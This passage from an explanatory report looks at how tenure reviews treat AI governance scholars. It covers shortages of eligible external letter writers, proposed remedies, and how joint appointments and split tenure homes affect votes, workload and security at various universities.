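For now, the nearest evidence comes from reviews of journal manuscripts. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) measures how many co-authorship links separate a reviewer from a manuscript's authors. The estimated chance of recommending rejection was 7.1% for the closest reviewers and 20.4% for the most distant. The model compares reviewers of the same manuscript, so differences in manuscript quality do not explain the gap.

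Distant reviewers may be harsher because they understand the work less well, or close ones may be lenient towards friends and allies. The arm's-length rule makes sense if the problem is leniency, but if distant reviewers don't understand the work, the rule can do harm in a field where few people are both knowledgeable and unconnected to the candidate.

### Forty possible letter writers

Suppose there are 40 senior scholars of AI governance, counting anyone with enough experience to judge a whole record in the field. The hypothetical candidate with ten publications on auditing AI has written papers with nine of them, and a tenth was the candidate's PhD adviser. The other 30 include 11 academics below the rank of full professor, six people who work at companies or think tanks, and six full professors at universities that the department does not regard as peers.

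The table compares AI governance with a field ten times as large. In both fields, the candidate has ten co-authors and advisers among the senior scholars, and the later rules remove the same proportions.

| Scholars remaining | AI governance | Larger field |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 400 |
| Without co-authors and advisers | 30 | 390 |
| Without academics below full professor | 19 | 247 |
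| Without companies and think tanks | 13 | 169 |
| Without universities outside the peer group | 7 | 91 |

The arm's-length rule excludes a quarter of the potential reviewers in the small field but only 2.5% in the large one, because a candidate's number of co-authors depends mostly on how they work, not on the size of the field. A candidate who writes conference papers with four or five authors loses eligible reviewers quickly, while a philosopher who writes alone might lose only an adviser.

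The rule on rank is also harder for a young field to meet, because it has had less time to produce full professors. The Harvard FAS report quotes a member of Harvard's Standing Committee on Women, who said that women and faculty of colour often create or extend fields, and that older full professors may have fixed ideas about what belongs in a field.

Seven letters would satisfy Cornell but not Stanford. Seven names also leave little room for refusals. *Testing Reviewer Suggestions Derived from Bibliometric Specialty Approximations in Real Research Evaluations* (2018) describes how a Brussels university chose reviewers for six fellowship applicants. It applied similar exclusions for co-authors, shared institutions and low rank. The coordinators needed three reviews and selected about twice as many potential reviewers. At that ratio, six letters would require about 12 names.

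Other universities will want letters from the same seven people. In Schlozman's survey, a tenure letter took an average of 10.6 hours, so writing five in a year would take more than a working week.

Some of these exclusions are optional. If the department accepted full professors from any university, it would have 13 names, or 19 if it also accepted people from companies and think tanks. Harvard's handbook already allowed the first change, but departments had misread it. Computer science departments could already ask company researchers for letters, though a political science department might have found that harder to justify.

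Computational legal studies, a young field between law and computer science, has a similar problem with peer review. *Sharing and Caring* (2022) argues that a strict ban on reviews by past collaborators would shift many reviews to less connected and perhaps less experienced scientists. The problem should shrink as the field grows, but not soon enough to help someone who comes up for tenure next year.

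### Letters that each cover part of the record

A department that runs out of eligible AI governance scholars can turn to the parent disciplines, which have plenty of full professors. For the hypothetical candidate, it might ask two computer scientists, two lawyers and two philosophers. Each could judge only the publications in their own field.

The file could look weak even if every letter is honest and fairly positive. If reviewers are asked to compare the candidate with other scholars, the philosophers will probably find two articles too few. The lawyers may say the legal argument is sound but they cannot assess the experiments. The candidate's main achievement may be an audit method that works technically and would also stand up in court, and nobody has been asked to judge that combination.

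A tenured professor quoted in the Harvard report had seen letters in a small, interdisciplinary field come from people who could evaluate only "a small fraction" of the work. The professor said that so many letters were required that the department would "run out of people" and end up going to less distinguished scholars.

Distant reviewers may also rely on surface signals such as prestige. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's essay on research funding, argues that this happens when strict conflict-of-interest rules lead to panels without expertise in the subject. A philosopher who cannot assess a machine-learning paper might similarly look up the conference's reputation. The essay does not test its observation, and some distant reviewers will do better. A good lawyer can often tell whether an interdisciplinary paper asks an important question, even if they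 cannot check the code.

### A profession's norms in a willing department

Milligan argues in University Affairs that external letters can defeat a candidate whose department and dean both want interdisciplinary work. Even colleagues in the same discipline lack the expertise to judge one another's research. A lone historian of Canada in a department of Americanists would struggle to explain which journals matter. A faculty-wide committee knows even less, so both the department and the committee defer to outside experts, who apply the standards of their profession. A dean who has encouraged the candidate for years has little influence at this point.

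Milligan imagines a letter about a historian without a book. The reviewer writes that the candidate "would not be tenured at my university", but that the candidate's own university can go ahead with tenure because it seems to care more about interdisciplinary scholarship. One such letter raises doubts, and two put the candidate's case at risk.

This is one historian's experience, and nobody seems to know how often such letters arrive. A department can also choose its reviewers, and digital historians asked to review another digital historian may not insist on a book. The argument is most convincing when too few such reviewers are eligible, as in the invented count.

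Unlike history, which has one well-known standard for tenure, AI governance has no established profession, so its scholars may face several standards at once. A candidate could hardly meet them all in six years. However, a committee that sees the letter writers disagree about what counts toward tenure might trust its own judgement more.

The prospect of external letters can influence research long before anyone writes them. One assistant professor told the Harvard committee that they had put off work in an emerging field until a second project because more interdisciplinary work would be harder to assess for tenure. UC Riverside's *General Guidance and Tip Sheet* tells candidates to be selective about collaborations so that letter writers will see them as experts in something.

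Milligan wants to make the profession more open by having interdisciplinary historians publish in leading disciplinary journals, such as the *American Historical Review*, so that future letter writers come to respect this kind of work. A commenter objected that those journals' referees would gradually make these historians more traditional. Both could be right, since the first scholars to follow the advice might have to make compromises that later ones would not. The strategy would also take years to help anyone.

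### Proposed remedies

Most proposals start by improving the mix of letter writers. Georgetown University's *Promoting the interdisciplinary faculty member* calls for reviewers from both main fields and senior scholars from the "bridge" between them. *Interdisciplinary Hiring, Tenure and Promotion*, by Pfirman, Martin and colleagues, recommends combining people who work on closely related problems with eminent specialists who know the area. The Harvard committee proposed writing to two or more groups, each with its own list of scholars for comparison, so that experts would only have to judge the work they know.

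Separate lists would spare the philosophers an unfair comparison, but the department would still need the few interdisciplinary scholars who can judge the whole record.

Covering every field may also require more letters, which adds to the burden and to the risk of a bad one. If each letter independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious reservation, the chance of at least two letters with reservations is 11% with six letters and 34% with 12. A sensible committee would worry less about two reservations among 12 letters than among six, but a committee that reacts as Milligan describes might not.

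A simpler remedy is to explain the appointment in the request. Georgetown proposes telling letter writers that the university appointed and supported the scholar to bridge fields. Pfirman and colleagues suggest enclosing the agreement that set out the criteria when the scholar was hired. This should be easy, since all but two of the universities whose templates Cervato and colleagues studied let chairs modify them.

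Explaining the job will help a letter writer who would otherwise have misunderstood it, but may not change the mind of one who understands it and disapproves. The reviewer in Milligan's imagined letter already knows that the department values interdisciplinary work, and uses this to suggest that the department's standards are lower. The department would at least not invite this remark if it didn't ask whether the candidate would get tenure elsewhere. Cervato and colleagues recommend asking letter writers not to answer that question and not to compare the candidate with others.

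The Harvard committee disagreed about comparisons, concluding that a list of names gives letter writers a common reference point. One professor argued that without a list, letter writers would simply support tenure and their letters would contain little information. The committee's compromise was to let letter writers replace names they considered unsuitable. For an AI governance scholar, that seems better than a fixed list of computer scientists or no comparison.

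Universities could also relax the rules on who may write letters. The Harvard committee would sometimes allow letters from outstanding associate professors in emerging fields. It would also accept letters from collaborators and past mentors, but keep them separate and not count them towards the required ten. A co-author can explain who designed an experiment and who did the legal analysis, which an outsider can only guess. But co-authors have an interest in praising joint work, so it makes sense to keep their letters separate.

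People outside universities may be the best judges of whether governance research was useful. Pfirman and colleagues suggest asking them when a scholar has worked with communities or other outside groups. A regulator could say whether an agency adopted the candidate's audit method, and a company engineer whether the method found real faults. But these reviewers may not know what a tenure case requires, and an AI company may have a stake in research that criticises or promotes its products. A committee could reasonably use their letters as evidence of practical impact and leave the judgement of scholarship to academics.

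Unusual letter writers may hurt the candidate's case even if their letters are good. Pfirman and colleagues report that committees reviewing interdisciplinary cases often ask why the letters came from a different set of institutions than usual, and why the letter writers did not know some of the candidate's work. They suggest adding standard answers to the file, so that committees do not mistake these features for faults in the candidate. Such answers are more important because the results of Madera and colleagues suggest that a well-informed letter from a less prestigious university could carry less weight than a vague one from a famous department.

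None of these remedies appears to have been tested on actual tenure cases. They come mainly from administrators and committees with long experience of reading files. UC Merced offers some indirect evidence for asking every letter writer the same specific questions, from research that found job interviews predict performance better when they are structured. A university could test this without risking anyone's career by sending retired professors an old, anonymised file. Half would receive the usual request, and the other half one that explained the appointment and asked specific questions.

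## Joint appointments and split tenure homes

A department can explain a candidate's job to external letter writers only if the university has decided what the job is. For someone who works in two fields, much depends on which unit holds the tenure. Universities use four main arrangements, which differ in who votes, whose criteria apply and what happens if two units disagree. The evidence comes from rules and agreements, and from reports by people who run joint appointments. It shows how universities intend to treat these candidates, but not how often the candidates get tenure.

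### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is one tenure home plus a courtesy title in another department. Stanford usually commits no money or space to a courtesy appointment, and the holder has no vote in the second department. The home department decides on tenure by its own criteria, and the courtesy title ends if it denies tenure. A courtesy department that dislikes the candidate's work can normally only let the title lapse. The University of Michigan (2004) calls similar posts "dry" appointments, but its guidelines recommend that the second unit see all the review materials and take some part in the review.

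In the second arrangement, two units share the salary but only one is the tenure home. The University of Washington's *Where does tenure reside?* confirms that a unit can pay a professor who has no tenure there. The tenure home's policies usually govern the review, as they do under *Chapter 6* of the University of Michigan's faculty handbook.

Universities disagree about whether the second unit should vote on tenure. Under Duke's *Template for Memorandum of Understanding*, only the selected department or school votes, though review committee members from elsewhere may attend its meetings and speak. Under Northeastern's *Tenure and Promotion of Jointly Appointed Faculty*, the second unit's tenured faculty elect one additional voting member to the home unit's committee. If both units belong to the same college, the second unit's head usually writes an evaluation too, but does not judge the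 candidate by that unit's tenure criteria.

Louisiana State University (LSU) gives the unit with the smaller share of a joint appointment a full vote on tenure without making it a tenure home. Under LSU's *Joint Appointment Procedures* for the humanities and social sciences, that unit votes first and sends its report to the tenure home. If the two units strongly disagree, the dean can still recommend tenure. The dean may move the candidate full-time to the tenure home if only the tenure home is in favour. If only the other unit is in favour, the joint appointment continues, so the tenure home could gain a permanent colleague it voted against.

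The third arrangement is tenure in two departments. The University of Washington allows a split of 50/50 or 67/33, and faculty in both units vote. At Michigan, each unit usually applies its own tenure policies, so the candidate may have to meet two standards.

Stanford designates one department as primary even when the split is equal. The primary department votes first, and the second votes only if the first vote is positive and the dean agrees. If the second department then votes no, the case goes forward as a full-time appointment in the primary one. If the primary department votes no, Stanford expects the appointment to end, but the second department may conduct its own full review if it has a position and the money to pay for it.

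The fourth arrangement is tenure in a school or college without departments. At the University of Washington, this tenure belongs to the school or college as a whole. Its faculty vote using its own criteria, and no second unit can disagree with them, although the provost still might. This could suit an AI governance scholar in a policy or information school, where the voters come from several fields. But law schools usually have no departments either, and nearly all their voters are lawyers.

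### Two votes on one candidate

Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate needs the approval of two departments and that each approves 85% of such candidates. If the departments' votes are independent, about 72% of candidates (0.85 × 0.85) win both approvals. If the departments always agree, 85% do, the highest figure possible.

Actual votes probably fall between these extremes. The two departments often read the same file and letters, and the second may know how the first voted. If the second department approves 95% of the candidates the first approved, 81% of all candidates win both votes.

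The effect on the candidate's job depends on what the university does when the votes differ. The table uses the same invented approval rate.

| Rule for keeping the job | Independent votes | Departments always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both departments must approve | 72% | 85% |
| The home department must approve | 85% | 85% |
| Approval by either is enough | 98% | 85% |

Under the last rule, a joint appointment is safer than an ordinary one. LSU's procedures come close to this rule when the dean and provost support the candidate, and Stanford's do when the second department can afford to take over the whole appointment. A candidate offered a joint post should therefore ask how many departments vote and what happens after a split vote.

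Salary costs can also affect tenure votes. *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* describes a single process for joint hires at Northwestern University, in which faculty outside the home department vote first. If they vote no, the home department has to decide whether to grant tenure as a full-time appointment. A department that had planned to pay two-thirds of the salary would then have to pay all of it, and might refuse a candidate it would have approved if it were paying only its original share.

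The 85% rate may be too high for candidates who work across fields, since each department may credit only part of their record. If each department approved 70% of such candidates, both would approve 49% if their votes were independent, and at most 70% if they always agreed. No university appears to have published the real figures.

### Meetings and courses in two departments

A joint appointment can reduce a scholar's output before the tenure vote. Almost all the interviewees for *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* complained about service and administrative work. One said that "being on double the amount of committees" was "inhuman", and another described teaching across departments as an administrative nightmare.

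Some duties do not shrink with the size of the appointment. Suppose a full-time member of a department spends 100 hours a year on service, 40 in meetings that everyone attends and 60 on committee work. Someone with half an appointment in each of two departments might do half the committee work in each but would still attend all the meetings, for a total of 40 + 30 + 40 + 30 = 140 hours. Over six years, the additional 240 hours would amount to six full working weeks, a small loss of research time even if neither department asks for more than its fair share.

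Teaching is easier to divide. Northwestern and Northeastern settle the split before hiring, usually one-third and two-thirds, and service duties tend to fall in the main department. Michigan wants the total load comparable to that of colleagues with a single appointment, and recommends coordinating courses and cross-listing some of them.

In guidance from a council of environmental deans and directors, Pfirman and colleagues advise against equal splits for junior faculty because the demands on their time can become excessive. They prefer 60:40 or 70:30, with the larger share in the home department. Miami University's *Joint Faculty Guide* describes 75:25 as common, while Duke's template assumes 50:50 for a "true" joint appointment.

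At the University of Washington, if a scholar's primary appointment ends, a second unit that holds half the tenure becomes the primary one. With a 67/33 split, the second appointment also ends unless that unit offers to raise its share to at least half. The uneven split, though easier to live with before tenure, may therefore give less protection later.

### Computer science and law

*Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide*, a white paper by researchers at Boston University and Georgetown University, is the closest thing to a study of joint appointments in AI governance. Its topics include algorithmic bias, privacy and the power of online platforms. It draws on an April 2020 workshop of 35 experts and later interviews, and does not claim to be comprehensive. Most of the advice comes from people who had already succeeded in working across the two fields, and it might have been even more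 pessimistic if the sample had included people who had been refused tenure.

Most interviewees said that interdisciplinary work earned little credit towards tenure in traditional departments. A joint hire may face this problem in both departments. If each applies its ordinary standard and treats work for the other as a bonus, a scholar with a full-time workload may have only half a record in each.

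The two fields also organise careers differently. Many law schools hire associate professors and promote them to full professor when they receive tenure. Most other departments hire assistant professors, promote them to associate professor at tenure and consider them for full professor several years later. A joint candidate might therefore use the same file to apply for full professor in one unit and associate professor in the other.

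Law schools and computer science departments often follow different academic calendars. If their reviews fall at different times, the candidate may have to prepare two files. When units cannot agree on a single review process, Michigan asks them to synchronise and shorten their separate ones.

Joint hires also face conflicting expectations about funding. Law schools have historically paid their professors almost entirely from tuition, and do not formally count grants towards tenure. Computer science departments expect professors to raise money for their research and graduate students. A joint hire may spend months on a grant application that one department considers essential and the other ignores. The white paper suggests that law schools give credit for grants without requiring them, since a requirement might distort legal research.

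Both sides also distrust each other's publications. One interviewee said that to computer scientists and information scientists, law review articles "look like a hack job", partly because they lack peer review. Interviewees also considered it virtually impossible to get tenure in computer science with qualitative or less technical work. A leading computer scientist defended this, arguing that departments should not give tenure for shallow non-technical contributions, even those with a significant impact.

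This objection is reasonable if the contributions are shallow, but a department may be bad at telling which ones are. A careful interview study of why engineers ignore safety warnings could involve no new algorithms and still be difficult, original research. A sociotechnical safety scholar whose best work is like this would take a serious risk by choosing a traditional computer science department as a tenure home.

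Law schools are hard to enter for a different reason. Many hire only people with law degrees, and scholars hired without one usually have PhDs in economics, history or philosophy. Candidates from computer science or information schools have little chance of a primary appointment, even if their research fits the law school's plans, because the school does not think they can teach its core courses. The hypothetical candidate with ten publications on auditing AI, whose record looked best to the law school, might not be able to get a job at one.

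The white paper's main recommendation on tenure itself is that departments agree to modify their usual expectations for interdisciplinary hires. It recommends that the offer letter specify the research fields, the number and type of publications required in each, the pool of external reviewers and the make-up of the tenure committee. Law schools could promise in the letter to count legal and policy articles in peer-reviewed journals.

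Northwestern, which often makes joint hires, does not negotiate upfront what will count as a publication, and leaves the question to a committee in the home department. Candidates therefore have a clear incentive to publish what that department likes, though they can change their tenure home before the third-year review.

The white paper also concludes that most entry-level hires would benefit from a single tenure home, and that for most people without tenure the best option is a courtesy appointment with no duties in the second department. The exceptions are a few universities that reduce the teaching load, set clear standards and let the candidate decide over time whether to seek tenure in one department or both. Senior scholars have more freedom, since joint hires who already have tenure avoid the problem of a probationary record. Georgetown, for example, gave the computer scientist Matt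 Blaze tenure in two departments.

### Joint posts in AI

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has one of the largest current programmes of joint appointments. *Faculty Openings*, from its Schwarzman College of Computing, describes 50 new posts, 25 within the college and 25 shared with other departments. According to the college's *Shared Faculty* page, it has filled 20 of the shared posts since 2021. Each holder has one appointment in either electrical engineering and computer science or MIT's institute for data, systems and society, and a second in another department. They include Brian Hedden, in philosophy and AI, and Bailey Flanigan, in political science and computer science.

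The electrical engineering and computer science department reports to both the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and the School of Engineering, so a philosopher with a shared post there works under more deans than one who belongs only to the philosophy department. This could give the philosopher more allies or more people to satisfy. Outsiders cannot tell which applies at tenure review, because the college's *Faculty Resources* directs readers to an internal site for its promotion and tenure standards.

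An assistant professor who joined in the first year of shared hiring would normally come up for tenure in about 2027 or later. MIT could then compare the shared faculty with colleagues in the same departments, though 20 people are too few for a precise estimate and some may have arrived with tenure.

Johns Hopkins University runs a cross-school programme for more senior scholars, the Bloomberg Distinguished Professorships, which began in 2013 with 50 posts and has since more than doubled. The job advertisement *Bloomberg Distinguished Professor, Computational Social Sciences* offers an appointment in a social science department and at least one other unit, depending on the candidate's expertise. This lets the university fit the combination of departments to the person rather than fix it before the search.

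One holder is Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who is professor of AI alignment and governance in the university's schools of government and engineering. Hadfield told AIhub that the move came with a part-time appointment in computer science, her first in that field. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists her as professor of government and policy and research professor in computer science. Research professorships carry no tenure at many universities, so her tenure home is probably the school of government. She had already been a professor of law, economics and management elsewhere, so her appointment is a poor guide to what an assistant professor could expect.

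Daniel Ho's position at Stanford combines several forms of appointment. The university lists him as a professor of law and of political science, a professor of computer science by courtesy, and a senior fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Under the rules on courtesy appointments, the computer science title formally connects him to the department but does not give him a vote there.

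HAI can share a professor's appointment but cannot confer tenure. When a professor with posts in both HAI and a department comes up for tenure, a single committee with members from each prepares the case. The department votes first. If it approves and HAI does not, the professor moves fully into the department, which has up to five years to pay back HAI's share of the position and salary. That should make it easier for the department to vote yes than if it had to find the money at once.

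If the department votes no, HAI can conduct its own review and offer the scholar a fellowship without tenure. A scholar whose closest colleagues are all at HAI therefore depends on the department for a permanent professorship. If both approve, they share responsibility for the tenure guarantee, and the department takes over the whole position if HAI closes.

### Agreements, committees and criteria

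The usual remedies are a written agreement at hiring, a joint review committee and criteria that both units accept in advance. In *Interdisciplinary and collaborative work*, Klein and Falk-Krzesinski (2017) combined advice from earlier research, professional societies and university policies. They consider the written agreement pivotal because it can guide every later review. They recommend adding it to the tenure file so that the committee can see what the university asked the candidate to do.

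Under Michigan's guidelines, such an agreement should state which units will hold the tenure and in what proportion, how they will divide teaching and service, and what standards each will use. It should also cover office space, research money, mentors, the timing of reviews and the choice of a coordinating unit. Michigan further recommends that one unit promise at the outset to take the professor on full-time if the joint arrangement does not work, which it calls a right of retreat. If that right still applies after a split tenure vote, it removes much of the danger of giving a second unit a veto.

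Many universities now require a written agreement. The University of Michigan's *Joint Academic Appointments Instructions* for 2026–27 require one for joint appointments with an assigned share of effort, but not for dry appointments, which have none. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* requires one for every split except 100/0, and Michigan State University's *Best Practices for Managing Joint Appointments* for all joint appointments.

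An agreement is especially useful when the people who made it have left. Pfirman and colleagues point out that department chairs rotate, so a junior professor may have to justify the post to a new chair who never wanted it. They also warn about posts that start with temporary funding, because the departments may have to begin paying the salary around the time of the tenure decision. A department with doubts about the research would then also have a financial reason to vote no.

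However, a written agreement cannot make a sceptical department value the work. If it names acceptable journals in detail, it may also discourage a scholar from following an unexpected result into another field. Michigan allows the units to wait until the third year to plan a new assistant professor's tenure review. This gives them time to learn what the research looks like, but by then half the candidate's tenure clock has passed.

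Pfirman and colleagues think a joint committee is the best form of review and separate reviews by two departments are probably the worst. Michigan also prefers a single process, which it hopes will reduce the candidate's sense of "double jeopardy". With one committee, the candidate prepares one file, and someone from each field can answer questions about that field's publications.

But if both departments still vote on a joint committee's report, the second veto remains, although the two votes are more likely to agree. In the invented example, that would raise the rate at which both approve from 72% towards 85%. Removing the second veto requires the second unit to give up its separate vote, as under Duke's template, or accept a seat on the home unit's committee, as at Northeastern.

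Rule changes before Lehigh's faculty senate would require the dean to appoint a special committee by a new hire's second semester to assess the person's contributions to the other unit. The committee would typically consist of three to five tenured professors from outside the home department, who could follow the work for years before the tenure vote. LSU similarly tries to prevent disagreement by having the candidate, both unit heads and an associate dean meet annually to discuss the publications each unit expects.

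Agreement on criteria seems hardest to reach. Klein and Falk-Krzesinski report that many medical schools and health research institutions had policies that recognised interdisciplinary or team research, but most still relied on traditional criteria with minor changes. Only a handful had criteria designed for such work, and these were vague. In a 2010 analysis of 11 universities that had tried to remove barriers to interdisciplinary careers, none had a separate policy. Some respondents worried that new rules would replace one set of restrictions with another.

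Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these remedies changes tenure outcomes. The closest evidence Klein and Falk-Krzesinski describe comes from Arizona State University's School of Arts, Media and Engineering, which introduced interdisciplinary committees and a new scheme for weighing different kinds of work. Preliminary findings from 2009 suggested that faculty and evaluators understood expectations better and had more confidence in the process. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that tenure decisions changed. Klein and Falk-Krzesinski call for research on the medium- and long-term effects of such reforms.

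A researcher could use Northeastern's records to test whether its rules on joint appointments changed tenure rates. The faculty senate passed the rules in October 2013, and the trustees approved them in June 2014. The study could compare tenure rates for joint appointees before and after the change, using professors with single appointments to account for other changes at the university. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 72% to 85% would require about 150 joint cases from each period, so several universities would probably have to pool their records. The comparison should also include joint appointees who left before a vote.

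### One tenure home or two

A single tenure home gives a junior scholar one main standard to meet and one chair clearly responsible for advice. It reduces the risk of a second veto and usually means fewer meetings. It also makes it harder for each department to assume that the other will provide a mentor or defend the case. These strong reasons explain why *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* recommends a single home for most entry-level hires, even though its purpose is to encourage work across fields.

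The main disadvantage is that the home department may count only the part of the record it recognises. The colleagues who best understand the rest may have no vote, so the candidate has little reason to write for them before tenure. As a result, someone hired to connect law and computer science could spend six years doing fairly ordinary computer science.

A second tenure home gives the other field a formal say and the professor more security after tenure. According to the University of Washington, tenure guarantees funding from the unit that grants it, and people may see it as a sign of status there. Without that guarantee, the second unit may withdraw more easily when its budget or priorities change. The University of Southern California's checklist, which Pfirman and colleagues reprint, treats secondary appointments below full professor as fixed-term arrangements.

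For most assistant professors in AI governance, the best compromise is probably one tenure home with a voting representative from the second unit, as at Northeastern. The representative can explain unfamiliar work to the committee but cannot block the case alone. One vote may not overcome a hostile majority, so the candidate would still want the home department's criteria in writing.

Tenure in two departments makes more sense when the professor already has tenure elsewhere, or when one department has promised to take the professor full-time if the other refuses tenure. An assistant professor who would need two approvals and has no such promise should probably ask for a courtesy title instead.

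A school without departments could be better than any of these if its tenured faculty already include people who do similar work. *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* quotes an interviewee who preferred new units because they can set their own norms instead of fighting old ones. But a new school may not have agreed on those norms when its first assistant professors arrive, and they will have few earlier tenure cases to infer them from. The white paper advises candidates to get such schools' tenure expectations in writing.
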